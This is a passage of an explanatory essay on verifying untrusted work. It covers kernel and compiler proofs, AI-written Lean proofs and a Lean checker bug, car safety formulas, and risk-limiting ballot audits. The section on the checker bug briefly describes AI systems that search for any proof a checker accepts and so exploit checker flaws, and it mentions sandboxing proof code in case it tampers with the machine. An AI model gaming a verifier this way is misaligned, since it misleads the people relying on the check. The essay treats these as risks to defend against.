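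The checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a proof that passes is equally good even if its author is a liar. People wrote the checker, so the verification argument still applies to it. But instead of relying on the maker of each program, a sceptic can rely on one small checker that thousands of people use and that other groups can reimplement from scratch.

### Proving the core of an operating system

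A *kernel* is the core of an operating system. It has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification. The kernel, also called seL4, had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which specifies the processor's individual instructions.

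The team described seL4 at three levels. An abstract specification sets out what the kernel should do, such as what happens when a program requests memory, but not how the kernel does it. A second version adds the algorithms and data structures, and the third is the C program itself. The proof shows that the second version allows everything the C program can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the second version can do, so the C program can't do anything the abstract specification forbids. The proof assumes nothing about the programs running on top of the kernel, which may be buggy or hostile.

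Students using seL4 in several projects and other engineers adapting it to a second type of processor had already found 16 bugs in the C code. The proof revealed another 144. Before that, while proving that the two specifications matched, the team had made about 500 changes to them, roughly half because of mistakes in the design. A proof finds bugs that users miss because it can't be completed until the code handles every case the programmer forgot, however rarely that case comes up.

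Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools that other projects could reuse. It came to 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C.

The proof also depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists for the current version:

| What the proof assumes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as the mathematical model predicts | A faulty chip or a cosmic ray changes something in memory |
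| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors) | People reviewed it by hand and missed a mistake |
| The start-up code is correct (about 1,200 lines) | The kernel starts in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
| No other device interferes with the kernel's memory | A network card with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel |
| The proof assistant checked this proof correctly | The checker has a bug that this proof happens to trigger |

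In 2009 the list also included the compiler. For some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the binary matches the C code, so a corrupted compiler is no longer a concern. The developers acknowledge where they fall short of this standard. On one question about how the kernel uses memory, they write that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". They also warn that their proof that programs can't read one another's secrets does not cover leaks through timing.

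The specification itself may be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof shows that the program has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third as long as the C code and uses simpler concepts, so mistakes in it are easier to find. This is a fair reply, but people still have to check the specification for mistakes.

### Testing what the proofs covered

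The seL4 project reports that nobody has found the verified code violating its specification since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every kind of code the proof doesn't cover. The report comes from the developers themselves, but the code and the proof are public, and a researcher who found a bug in the verified code would have good reason to announce it.

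Better evidence comes from outsiders who try to break proved software. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah published *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, wrote random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler had a bug. This method would miss a bug that all the compilers shared, as would a vote among programs. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

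One of these was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code requires. The researchers found six bugs in the part of CompCert that reads the C program, which the proof did not cover at the time. One made it give the wrong answer when comparing −1 with a number that was always 0 or 1. Two more problems came from CompCert's mathematical model of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the unproved part. After that, Csmith ran for six years of processor time without making CompCert produce wrong code. It never found optimization bugs in CompCert, though it had found them in all the other compilers.

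In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, which use several computers to keep a service running if one of them breaks. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unproved code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and other software. In one case, a server that crashed while replacing its saved data could lose it. Three were in specifications, one of which failed to require that the system carry out each request exactly once. The last two were in the verification tools, which could report success after the prover had crashed.

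Fonseca's team searched for eight months and found no mistakes in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. So the proofs did what they were claimed to do, but people who relied on the whole system were relying on more than the proofs. The three specification bugs are the most worrying, because running the checker again would never reveal them. Testers would at least know where to look for the others.

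### Which of the old objections survive?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that proofs would never give people much confidence in software. They wrote that mathematicians believe a theorem because their colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, use the result and find simpler versions, which exposes mistakes. They thought nobody would do this for a proof about a payroll program, because the proof would be extremely long and interest no one.

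The objection about reading is much weaker now that computers check every line. Human readers have trouble with long proofs even when they are interested. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that equal balls can't be packed more densely than in a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Referees worked on it for years and could say only that they were 99% certain. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Colleagues' scrutiny still matters, but they can now concentrate on the checker and on the libraries of definitions that many proofs share.

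De Millo and his co-authors also argued that real software keeps changing, so any proof would soon be out of date. This was a strong point when a proof took 20 years of work. But Hales reports that in 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. If AI can write proofs about software as quickly, makers could prove that each update meets its specification before installing it. The remaining objection from De Millo and his co-authors was that nobody can prove that a formal specification captures what people informally wanted. The bugs that Fonseca's team found in specifications show that this is still true.

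The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that mathematics can establish facts about a program as an abstract object, but not about a physical machine running it, because chips fail and wires break. His argument infuriated many computer scientists, but seL4's developers now acknowledge that their proofs can't rule out faults caused by cosmic rays. Fetzer was right that a proof can't make anyone certain that a car will brake, but neither can testing, and a passenger doesn't need certainty. Engineers can measure how often a chip fails, and if the software on it is proved correct, that failure rate accounts for much more of the remaining risk.

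### A theorem from an untrusted author

Mathematics is a purer test than software because a theorem doesn't depend on hardware that can fail. In 2026, AI systems began proving famous open conjectures. Most of the formal proofs are written in Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started developing at Microsoft in 2013.

One of these was the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of 0s and 1s, and we count how many times it reads the string. The conjecture implies that for most strings, a quantum computer can't answer with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

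A quantum computer's chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string. The *influence* of a bit is how much the polynomial changes when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all strings. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

Flipping bit 4 always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Bit 3 has an influence of only 0.01. Flipping bit 1 changes *f* by 0.2 when bit 2 is 1 and not at all when bit 2 is 0, so its influence is 0.02, and the same is true of bit 2 with the roles reversed. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial always lies between 0 and 1 and varies appreciably, at least one bit has a fairly large influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can then read the most influential bit, work out the remaining polynomial, and repeat until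 hardly any variation is left. It can then closely estimate the quantum computer's chance of answering yes.

In 2019 the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson welcomed their 19-page paper as approachable and clear, and noted that it contained the ideas he had expected a proof to need. He had not yet studied it closely, and the proof turned out to be wrong.

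Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2026 with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it. Neither reason depends on the startup or the model being honest. In 2019, by contrast, a reader who had not yet studied the argument had to rely mostly on the authors' reputation and the look of the paper.

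Aaronson found the experts' reading useful as a second check, but there may soon be proofs that no expert can read. Two weeks later, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove a generalized form of the hypothesis. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without sleeping.

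### What the reader still has to check

A reader who can't follow a proof can still ask what it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The formal version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

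Nobody could get a proof of that version past the checker, so someone would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis used this to replace "the two primes add up to the target" with a condition that 3 and 3 satisfy for every even target from 6 upwards. Six checkers correctly accepted the proof because the statement is true, but it is not the Goldbach conjecture. Out of 999,998 targets, 3 and 3 gave the right sum for only one.

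A competent reader would catch this in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. The company Axiom published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the writer of the Xena post had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right may be that the proof works, since most wrong definitions would make such an intricate theorem false.

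The checked theorem may also be narrower than the headline suggests. OpenAI published 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026. According to Xena, the code in about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In December its models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches a four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. One such space is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers one, while the accompanying papers extend the result to infinitely many.

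A passing check also doesn't validate the proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that they don't correspond. An AI can repair or replace an argument while translating a proof into Lean. This matters to anyone learning from the written proof, but it doesn't affect the validity of the formal theorem.

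Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, but the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave the author access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A determined sceptic would want to rent a similar machine from someone other than Anthropic.

Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors. The reader writes the theorem in one file, and the author supplies a proof in another. The tool confirms that the proof is of the reader's statement, that the author added no assumptions beyond a permitted list, and that Lean's checker accepts it. It runs the author's code in isolation in case the code tampers with the computer. But a proof can pass these checks without answering the reader's question if the question is badly posed. For example, if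 a reader asks for a proof that settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false, and leaves a blank for the answer, an author could fill the blank with "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove only that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself.

### When the checker was wrong

The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, which exploited a missing check in Lean. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, somebody reduced it three days later to a short proof of a plain falsehood, and Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of that report.

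The disproof had also passed an older version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently in a different language. That version had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the report about Lean, so nanoda protected users who had updated it. A third checker had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied that part of the official design.

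The case is a warning about proofs written by AI in particular. People who make honest mistakes seldom trigger a rare bug in the checker, but an AI system searching for anything the checker will accept may find such a bug without intending to deceive. De Moura responded by adding more checkers, and Lean now comes with four besides the official one (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, and also proved that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The official checker verified that proof, so the new checker is not wholly independent of the official one. The developers also made a version of the new checker in another programming language to guard against compiler bugs.

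A false theorem would now be accepted only if several programs had different bugs that all let it through. Relying on a Lean proof still means relying on people, but mostly on people who have no stake in the theorem. Readers also rely on their own understanding of what the theorem states.

### Proving a safe following distance

Parts of driving are precise enough to prove things about. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. One of them gives the smallest safe gap to the car in front. It supposes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates as hard as it can until it responds, and then brakes only as hard as its maker guarantees:

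gap = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² ÷ 2*b*(min) − *u*² ÷ 2*b*(max)

Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, *a* is its maximum acceleration, *b*(min) is the braking it guarantees, and *b*(max) is the front car's maximum braking. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe gap is zero.

Two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour. The rear car responds in half a second, accelerates at up to 3 metres per second squared and brakes at at least 4, while the front car brakes at up to 8. Before responding, the rear car covers 10 + 0.375, or about 10.4 metres, and speeds up to 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 21.5² ÷ 8, or 57.8 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20² ÷ 16, or 25 metres. The gap must therefore be 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

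Anyone can repeat this sum without an opinion of Mobileye, but the result is only as good as the numbers that go in:

| What changes | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 m |
| The rear car is sure to brake at 8 | 14 m |
| The rear car takes a full second to respond | 63 m |
| The front car hits something and stops dead | 68 m |
| The rear car's worn tyres allow braking at only 2 | 101 m |

In the last three cases, a car could keep the 43-metre gap and still crash, because each case breaks an assumption behind that figure. Wing recommends writing such assumptions into the problem as E, M ⊨ P, where E is the environment the program has to work in. This makes clear what the proof covers and lets engineers test each assumption separately, for example by measuring how well old tyres grip.

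Most driving rules are harder to turn into formulas. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) cites the British rule that a driver who has overtaken should return to the left promptly, but without cutting in. People learn what this means from an instructor, over many examples. A proof would need a specific distance in metres, and the right distance depends on what the driver behind is likely to do. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) calls the lack of clear requirements a significant bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems.

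### Nobody can specify a pedestrian

The following-distance rule also depends on the car correctly measuring the distance and speed of the car in front. If the vision software fails to detect that car, there is no gap to calculate and the proof does not apply. So a complete proof that a car will not hit pedestrians, for example, has to cover the software that detects them.

That software receives each image as a list of numbers. A two-megapixel camera produces six million of them, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A specification would have to define which lists show a pedestrian. It would have to include a woman in a wheelchair, a child in a dinosaur costume and a man with only his legs visible behind a van, but exclude a life-size photograph of a footballer on the side of a bus. Nobody knows how to write such a rule, so engineers train the software on labelled examples instead.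 Wing writes that verification of AI systems "will be limited to what can be formalized".

Researchers can prove narrower properties of a trained vision system, usually that small changes to a particular image will not change its answer. Suppose a system reports a stop sign whenever 2*x* − *y* is positive, where *x* and *y* are the brightness of two pixels. If *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2*x* − *y* lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so the system will report a stop sign for all of the infinitely many images in that range. Verification programs carry ranges like these through a network's many layers, and split them into smaller ranges when the result is too wide to settle the answer.

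These programs have improved quickly. α,β-CROWN won the annual competition for them every year from 2021 to 2025, and the competition's tasks have included networks that recognize traffic signs. But the networks are generally much smaller than those in a driverless car, and the proofs concern slight changes to images that somebody has already labelled. A proof that faint speckling cannot make a network miss the pedestrian in one photograph does not show that the network will detect a different pedestrian.

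Wing suggests specifying which data a system should handle, then proving that it works on that data. But Wing acknowledges that engineers would describe future data using the same assumptions they made when they built the system. If they left wheelchairs out of the training data, they will probably leave them out of the specification too. Statistical tests on new images from real streets can expose such an omission and estimate how often the system misses people. That estimate is not a proof, and it has the usual limits of measuring rare events.

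Engineers can make a car's safety depend less on recognizing pedestrians. A laser sensor measures the distance to whatever is in front of the car, and "do not drive into anything solid" is much easier to specify than "do not drive into a person". But a car that braked for every laser echo would stop for steam and plastic bags. It would also treat a child at the kerb like a lamp post, even though the child may run into the road.

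## Voting machines and audits of paper ballots

Counting votes is much easier to specify than recognizing a pedestrian, because each candidate's total should equal the number of people who voted for that candidate. Checking that a machine got the total right is harder. Ballots are secret, so officials can't ask voters afterwards how they voted, and a program that moves one vote in fifty to another candidate looks the same from the outside as one that counts correctly.

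Some American voting machines record votes only in electronic memory. If a losing candidate demands a recount, officials can do little more than read the same memory again. Louisiana is the only state that still uses such machines, according to MIT Election Lab's *What are post-election audits?*

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, argues that no inspection beforehand can establish whether a machine will count correctly. Rivest (2008) points out in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* that two swapped characters in a large program can cause an error at an unpredictable time, and that finding every such mistake is practically impossible. Officials can set a machine aside on election day and cast practice votes on it, but an accomplice at a real polling place could signal to the corrupt software that the votes there are real, and without that signal the software would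 count correctly. Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions tests in much the same way. Officials can also confirm that a machine is running the certified program, but that program may have bugs. Even if the program were mathematically proven correct, they would still have to establish that each machine was running it on election day. Rivest's advice is to "verify the election results, not the voting system".

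### What software independence requires

Rivest and Wack (2006) coined the term *software-independent* for a voting system in which an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. To test a system, Rivest imagines an attacker who can secretly replace all of its software. If the attacker could then rig an election without risk of detection, the system is not software-independent. The test matters even if no such attacker exists, because a careless programmer can do the same damage by accident.

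A paperless touchscreen machine is not software-independent, but an optical scanner is, because voters fill in paper ballots that people can count again without the machine. The scanner is *strongly* software-independent because officials can also correct a wrong result without holding the election again. A system that can only reveal that something went wrong is *weakly* software-independent. Some systems use cryptography to let voters check that their votes were counted, without revealing how they voted.

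The definition requires only that people could detect a wrong result. Somebody still has to check the paper ballots, and counting them all by hand after every election is slow and expensive.

### When auditors can stop counting

A *risk-limiting audit* checks a random sample of the paper and keeps going until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, or until people have counted every ballot. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop early when the reported winner actually lost, whatever the reason. Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, set out a version that needs nothing from the voting machines except the result. Suppose the machines report that Garcia beat Jones by 55% to 45%, and the law sets a risk limit of 5%:

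1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Draw a paper ballot at random and read it.
3. If it is a vote for Garcia, multiply the score by 1.1, which is twice her reported share. If it is a vote for Jones, multiply by 0.9, which is twice his.
4. If the score has reached 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit, stop and accept the result. Otherwise draw another ballot.
5. If the score is still short of 20 when drawing more ballots stops being worthwhile, count everything by hand and use that result.

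Two votes for Garcia followed by one for Jones take the score to 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.089. After 100 ballots that split 55 to 45, the score is 1.65. After 600 ballots that split 330 to 270, it is 20.2, which is high enough to end the audit.

To see why the risk is at most 5%, suppose the election was really a tie. Each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or 0.9, which average 1, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1. The gambler can't have more than a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, because otherwise he could stop there and leave with more than $1 on average. If Garcia actually lost, the score is even less likely to reach 20. If she lost by 45% to 55%, the audit would wrongly accept her victory less than once in 8,000 times.

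If a tie is the only alternative to the reported result, the score is also the number by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the result is right. A sceptic who starts by giving the result a 20% chance should give it 83% when the score reaches 20. A sceptic who wants more assurance can ask for a 1% risk limit, which requires a score of 100. That score raises the sceptic's estimate to 96%, while the expected number of ballots rises only from about 600 to about 920. The calculation does not depend on the honesty of the company that made the machines, because the company neither draws the ballots nor reads them.

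Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, give an approximate formula for the workload when the reported result is right:

expected ballots = 2 × ln(1 ÷ risk limit) ÷ margin²

| Reported result | Margin | Ballots expected at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 20 points | 150 |
| 55–45 | 10 points | 600 |
| 52.5–47.5 | 5 points | 2,400 |
| 51–49 | 2 points | 15,000 |
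| 50.5–49.5 | 1 point | 60,000 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of ballots an audit needs to sample. The number of people who voted hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of the total, so 600 ballots will do for a large county or for all of California. In a county with 100,000 voters and a one-point margin, though, officials may as well count every ballot. Most statewide races are not that close. Lindeman and colleagues found that the median expected sample was 307 ballots across 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008.

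These are averages, so some audits need larger samples. Ottoboni and colleagues note that a first sample of the expected size is enough only a little more than half the time. For a 90% chance of finishing in one round, officials need to draw two to four times as many ballots.

Drawing ballots in rounds can make an audit longer. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the score reaches its target at the 22nd ballot and then falls back. Auditors who draw 20 ballots at a time and calculate the score only at the end of each round don't stop until the 80th. The paper's own stopping rule takes account of the rounds and needs about half as many ballots as calculating the ordinary score at the end of each round.

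If a machine can export its reading of each ballot, auditors can compare individual readings with the paper. Lindeman and Stark (2012) give a rule for when to stop, using a 10% risk limit. With a one-point margin and no discrepancies, auditors can stop after 480 ballots, whereas the polling method would need about 46,000. They don't have to trust the exported readings, because they first check that the readings add up to the reported result and then compare a random sample with the paper. But they need to be able to match each reading to its paper ballot, and many voting systems don't allow that.

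### Virginia, Georgia and the states that require audits

In November 2024 Virginia audited its US Senate race, which Tim Kaine had won by about nine points. According to the Virginia Department of Elections' *Risk-limiting Audits*, officials in 125 of the state's 133 localities drew a total of 1,878 ballots and met the 10% risk limit in the first round. Virginia drew a little over three times the roughly 570 ballots expected under the formula for that margin and limit.

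The state also audited one congressional district by comparing whole batches of ballots with the machines' subtotals. The 19 batches it needed contained 137,627 ballots, 73 times as many as it examined in the audit of the entire state. Ballots from the same batch tend to resemble one another, and a machine fault may affect all of them. Lindeman and Stark observe that auditors can learn almost as much from 100 ballots drawn one at a time as from 100 entire precincts.

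Seven states required risk-limiting audits as of August 2026, according to MIT Election Lab. MAP's *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026), a survey of state laws, lists them as Colorado, Georgia, Maryland, Nevada, Rhode Island, Texas and Virginia, with Connecticut to follow in 2027. MAP counts 16 states in total because it includes pilots and optional audits. Texas, which was new to the list, scheduled audits for November 19 and 20, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Planning for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2026).

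Another 36 states require traditional audits, which generally check a fixed share of the machines, precincts or ballots. A fixed share is usually more than is needed to confirm a landslide and may be far too little for a close race. *Auditing Indian Elections* (Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues, 2019) makes this criticism of India's plan to check the paper slips from 5% of polling booths in each state assembly seat.

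Georgia did the most auditing in the 2026 midterms. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reported that state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to begin a record 20 audits. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reported that election workers counted over a million ballots by hand, and that their count matched the machines' on 99.98% of the votes. That is reassuring, but a match rate does not show who won without the margin, because a 0.02% discrepancy that is trivial in a race decided by two points could matter in one decided by 20 votes.

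Georgia's 2020 presidential race was so close that officials counted every ballot by hand. The margin was about a quarter of a percentage point. The hand count confirmed the winner, but the state kept the machines' totals as the official ones. Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws* concludes that it is still unclear whether an audit can overrule the reported result. If it can't, an audit may find that the wrong candidate was declared the winner without correcting the result, so it would not limit the risk of a wrong outcome as a risk-limiting audit is supposed to.

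### Lost boxes and unread printouts

An audit compares the machines' results with the paper ballots, so it is only as reliable as the paper. If someone has removed a box of ballots or added a forged one, a correctly conducted audit may still confirm the wrong winner. Mohanty and colleagues call an audit of unreliable paper "security theater". Officials therefore need a list of every batch and the number of ballots in it, which they can check against the number of people who voted. That number must also come from a reliable record. Rivest warns that if polling places sign voters in on a computer and keep no paper copy, the number depends on the software recording turnout correctly.

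Guarding the boxes means relying on people again. But observers from rival parties can follow a sealed box from a polling place to a warehouse without understanding software, and each has a reason to catch the other side cheating. Ottoboni and colleagues suggest drawing the first sample in polling places on election night, so that the boxes need guarding for less time. They also recommend rolling the dice that select the sample only after workers have put the ballots in a fixed order, because somebody who knew the numbers in advance could put honest-looking ballots in the positions to be checked.

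Ballots marked by a machine are a harder problem. At polling places in Georgia, every voter uses a touchscreen that prints a ballot, which the voter then takes to a scanner. If the touchscreen prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, the scanner will count a vote for that name, and so will any recount. Rivest counts these systems as software-independent, assuming that enough voters check the printout, and suggests educating voters if they don't.

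In 2020, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues tested whether voters notice when a machine changes their ballots. They set up a mock polling place with real voting machines, altered to put one error on each of 241 participants' ballots. Without prompting, 40% of participants looked over their ballots and 6.6% reported the error to a poll worker. At that rate, if machines altered one ballot in a hundred in a county with 100,000 voters, about 66 people would complain, while the margin could shift by up to two percentage points. Officials could not easily tell these complaints from those of voters who had touched the wrong name. The system would be weakly software-independent at best, because even if officials believed the complaints, the paper would not show what the other affected voters had wanted, and the election might have to be held again.

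Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, has defended the machines. After an audit of ballot images from the June 2026 runoff, he announced that every error had come from hand-marked ballots, according to The Citizen's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026). This is good evidence that printed ballots are easier to read than ones on which people have circled a name or half filled an oval, but it doesn't show that the touchscreens print what voters choose, because an image of a wrongly printed ballot looks clear. Voters who are blind or can't hold a pen need the machines. For everyone else, hand-marked paper seems the better choice, since a few ambiguous ovals do less harm than an error no recount can find.

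A third objection is that most people can't follow the statistics, so they still rely on experts. Even the officials who run the audits get the statistics wrong. Virginia's account of two 2021 audits gives the chance that one result was inaccurate as about 0.00256%, but it also reports over 99.743% confidence in that result, which means the first figure should have been about 0.256%. Neither 0.00256% nor 0.256% is the chance that the wrong person won, because that also depends on how likely an error was before the audit. People who can't follow the calculation may also struggle to tell a real audit from an imitation. MAP refuses to use the word "audit" for the partisan ballot reviews in Arizona and elsewhere in 2020 and 2021.

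Most voters will rely on someone else to check the result, but they can choose whom to trust. The losing party can send its own statistician to watch the dice rolls, read the ballots and repeat the multiplication on a pocket calculator, and that person would become famous for finding a mistake. Nobody outside a voting-machine company has the same chance to check its software. A voter who rejects statistics can ask for a full hand count, which takes longer but needs only people who can read and add.

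### What carries over to cars

A wrong vote count does no lasting harm if officials correct it before anyone takes office. A car acts on its software's decisions within a fraction of a second, and no audit can undo a collision. In Rivest's terms, a driverless car can be weakly software-independent but never strongly so. To some extent it already is, because people in a serious crash know it happened, whatever the software records. But those records can omit or misstate a near miss or the reason for a crash, and the public mostly learns about those from reports the company files.

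Ballots are also easier to check against a standard than driving is. Two people reading the same ballot will nearly always agree on what the machine should have recorded, but two good drivers may disagree about whether a car should have slowed down for a boy standing on the kerb. Some equipment could still do for cars part of what paper does in an election.

Most new American cars have a *crash recorder*, which saves a few seconds of data on speed and braking around an impact. An investigator can use it to check a company's claim that its car was going 5 miles an hour when it touched somebody. A recorder that ran for ten seconds after the first impact would have contradicted Cruise's draft statement that its car had stopped immediately. But many recorders save data only after a sudden change of speed or when an airbag inflates, and hitting a pedestrian may cause neither. The recorder also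 needs its own sensors. If it takes its speed from the driving software, a single fault could corrupt both, and the investigator would have no independent record, like someone recounting votes on a paperless machine. Even a good recorder can show only that a car braked late, not whether the car had detected the person in front of it.

For that, investigators need the car's *logs*, the detailed record of what its sensors picked up and what its software decided. A company could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, so that it couldn't rewrite them after learning which ones the auditors wanted. To check the mileage, the auditors could pick random moments from the driving the company claims, keep those when a car should have been in view of a public traffic camera, and look for the car in the footage.

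If Waymo had driven only 48 million of its reported 271 million miles, few enough that its cars would be no safer than human drivers, each moment the auditors checked would have about an 18% chance of matching the footage. Checking two moments would expose the lie 97% of the time. If 300 moments all matched, the auditors could say with 95% confidence that the company had made up less than 1% of its driving, at least on streets with cameras.

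Random sampling would be a poor way to look for hidden crashes because they are rare. At Waymo's reported rate, auditors would have to review about 1.5 million miles of logs to find one crash with an injury. They would do better to start from police reports and insurance claims and request the matching logs. Those logs would help them work out why a crash happened, although the driving software being investigated would have generated the record of what it detected. Raw camera images are more useful because a person can check whether there was a cyclist in the road.

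A separate emergency-braking system comes closest to offering both protection and evidence. With its own sensors and processor, it could stop the car for an obstacle whatever the driving software was doing, as the interlocks on the Therac-20 stopped the beam. Inspectors could test it on a track by setting the driving software to steer at a dummy and seeing whether the car stopped, without having to judge the software or the people who wrote it. The test would still be valid after an update to that software, provided that the braking system stayed the same. If the system also reported each intervention directly to a regulator, a sudden rise after an update would give warning, perhaps well before anyone was hurt.

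Such a system can't stop a car travelling at 45 miles an hour in time to avoid a child who runs out five metres ahead, and it wouldn't have kept Waymo's cars out of empty lanes that workers had closed. It will also sometimes brake for nothing, which gives companies a reason to turn it off. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, but the system was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. A track test with Volvo's system switched on would not have revealed this, so inspectors have to test the car exactly as it runs on the road.
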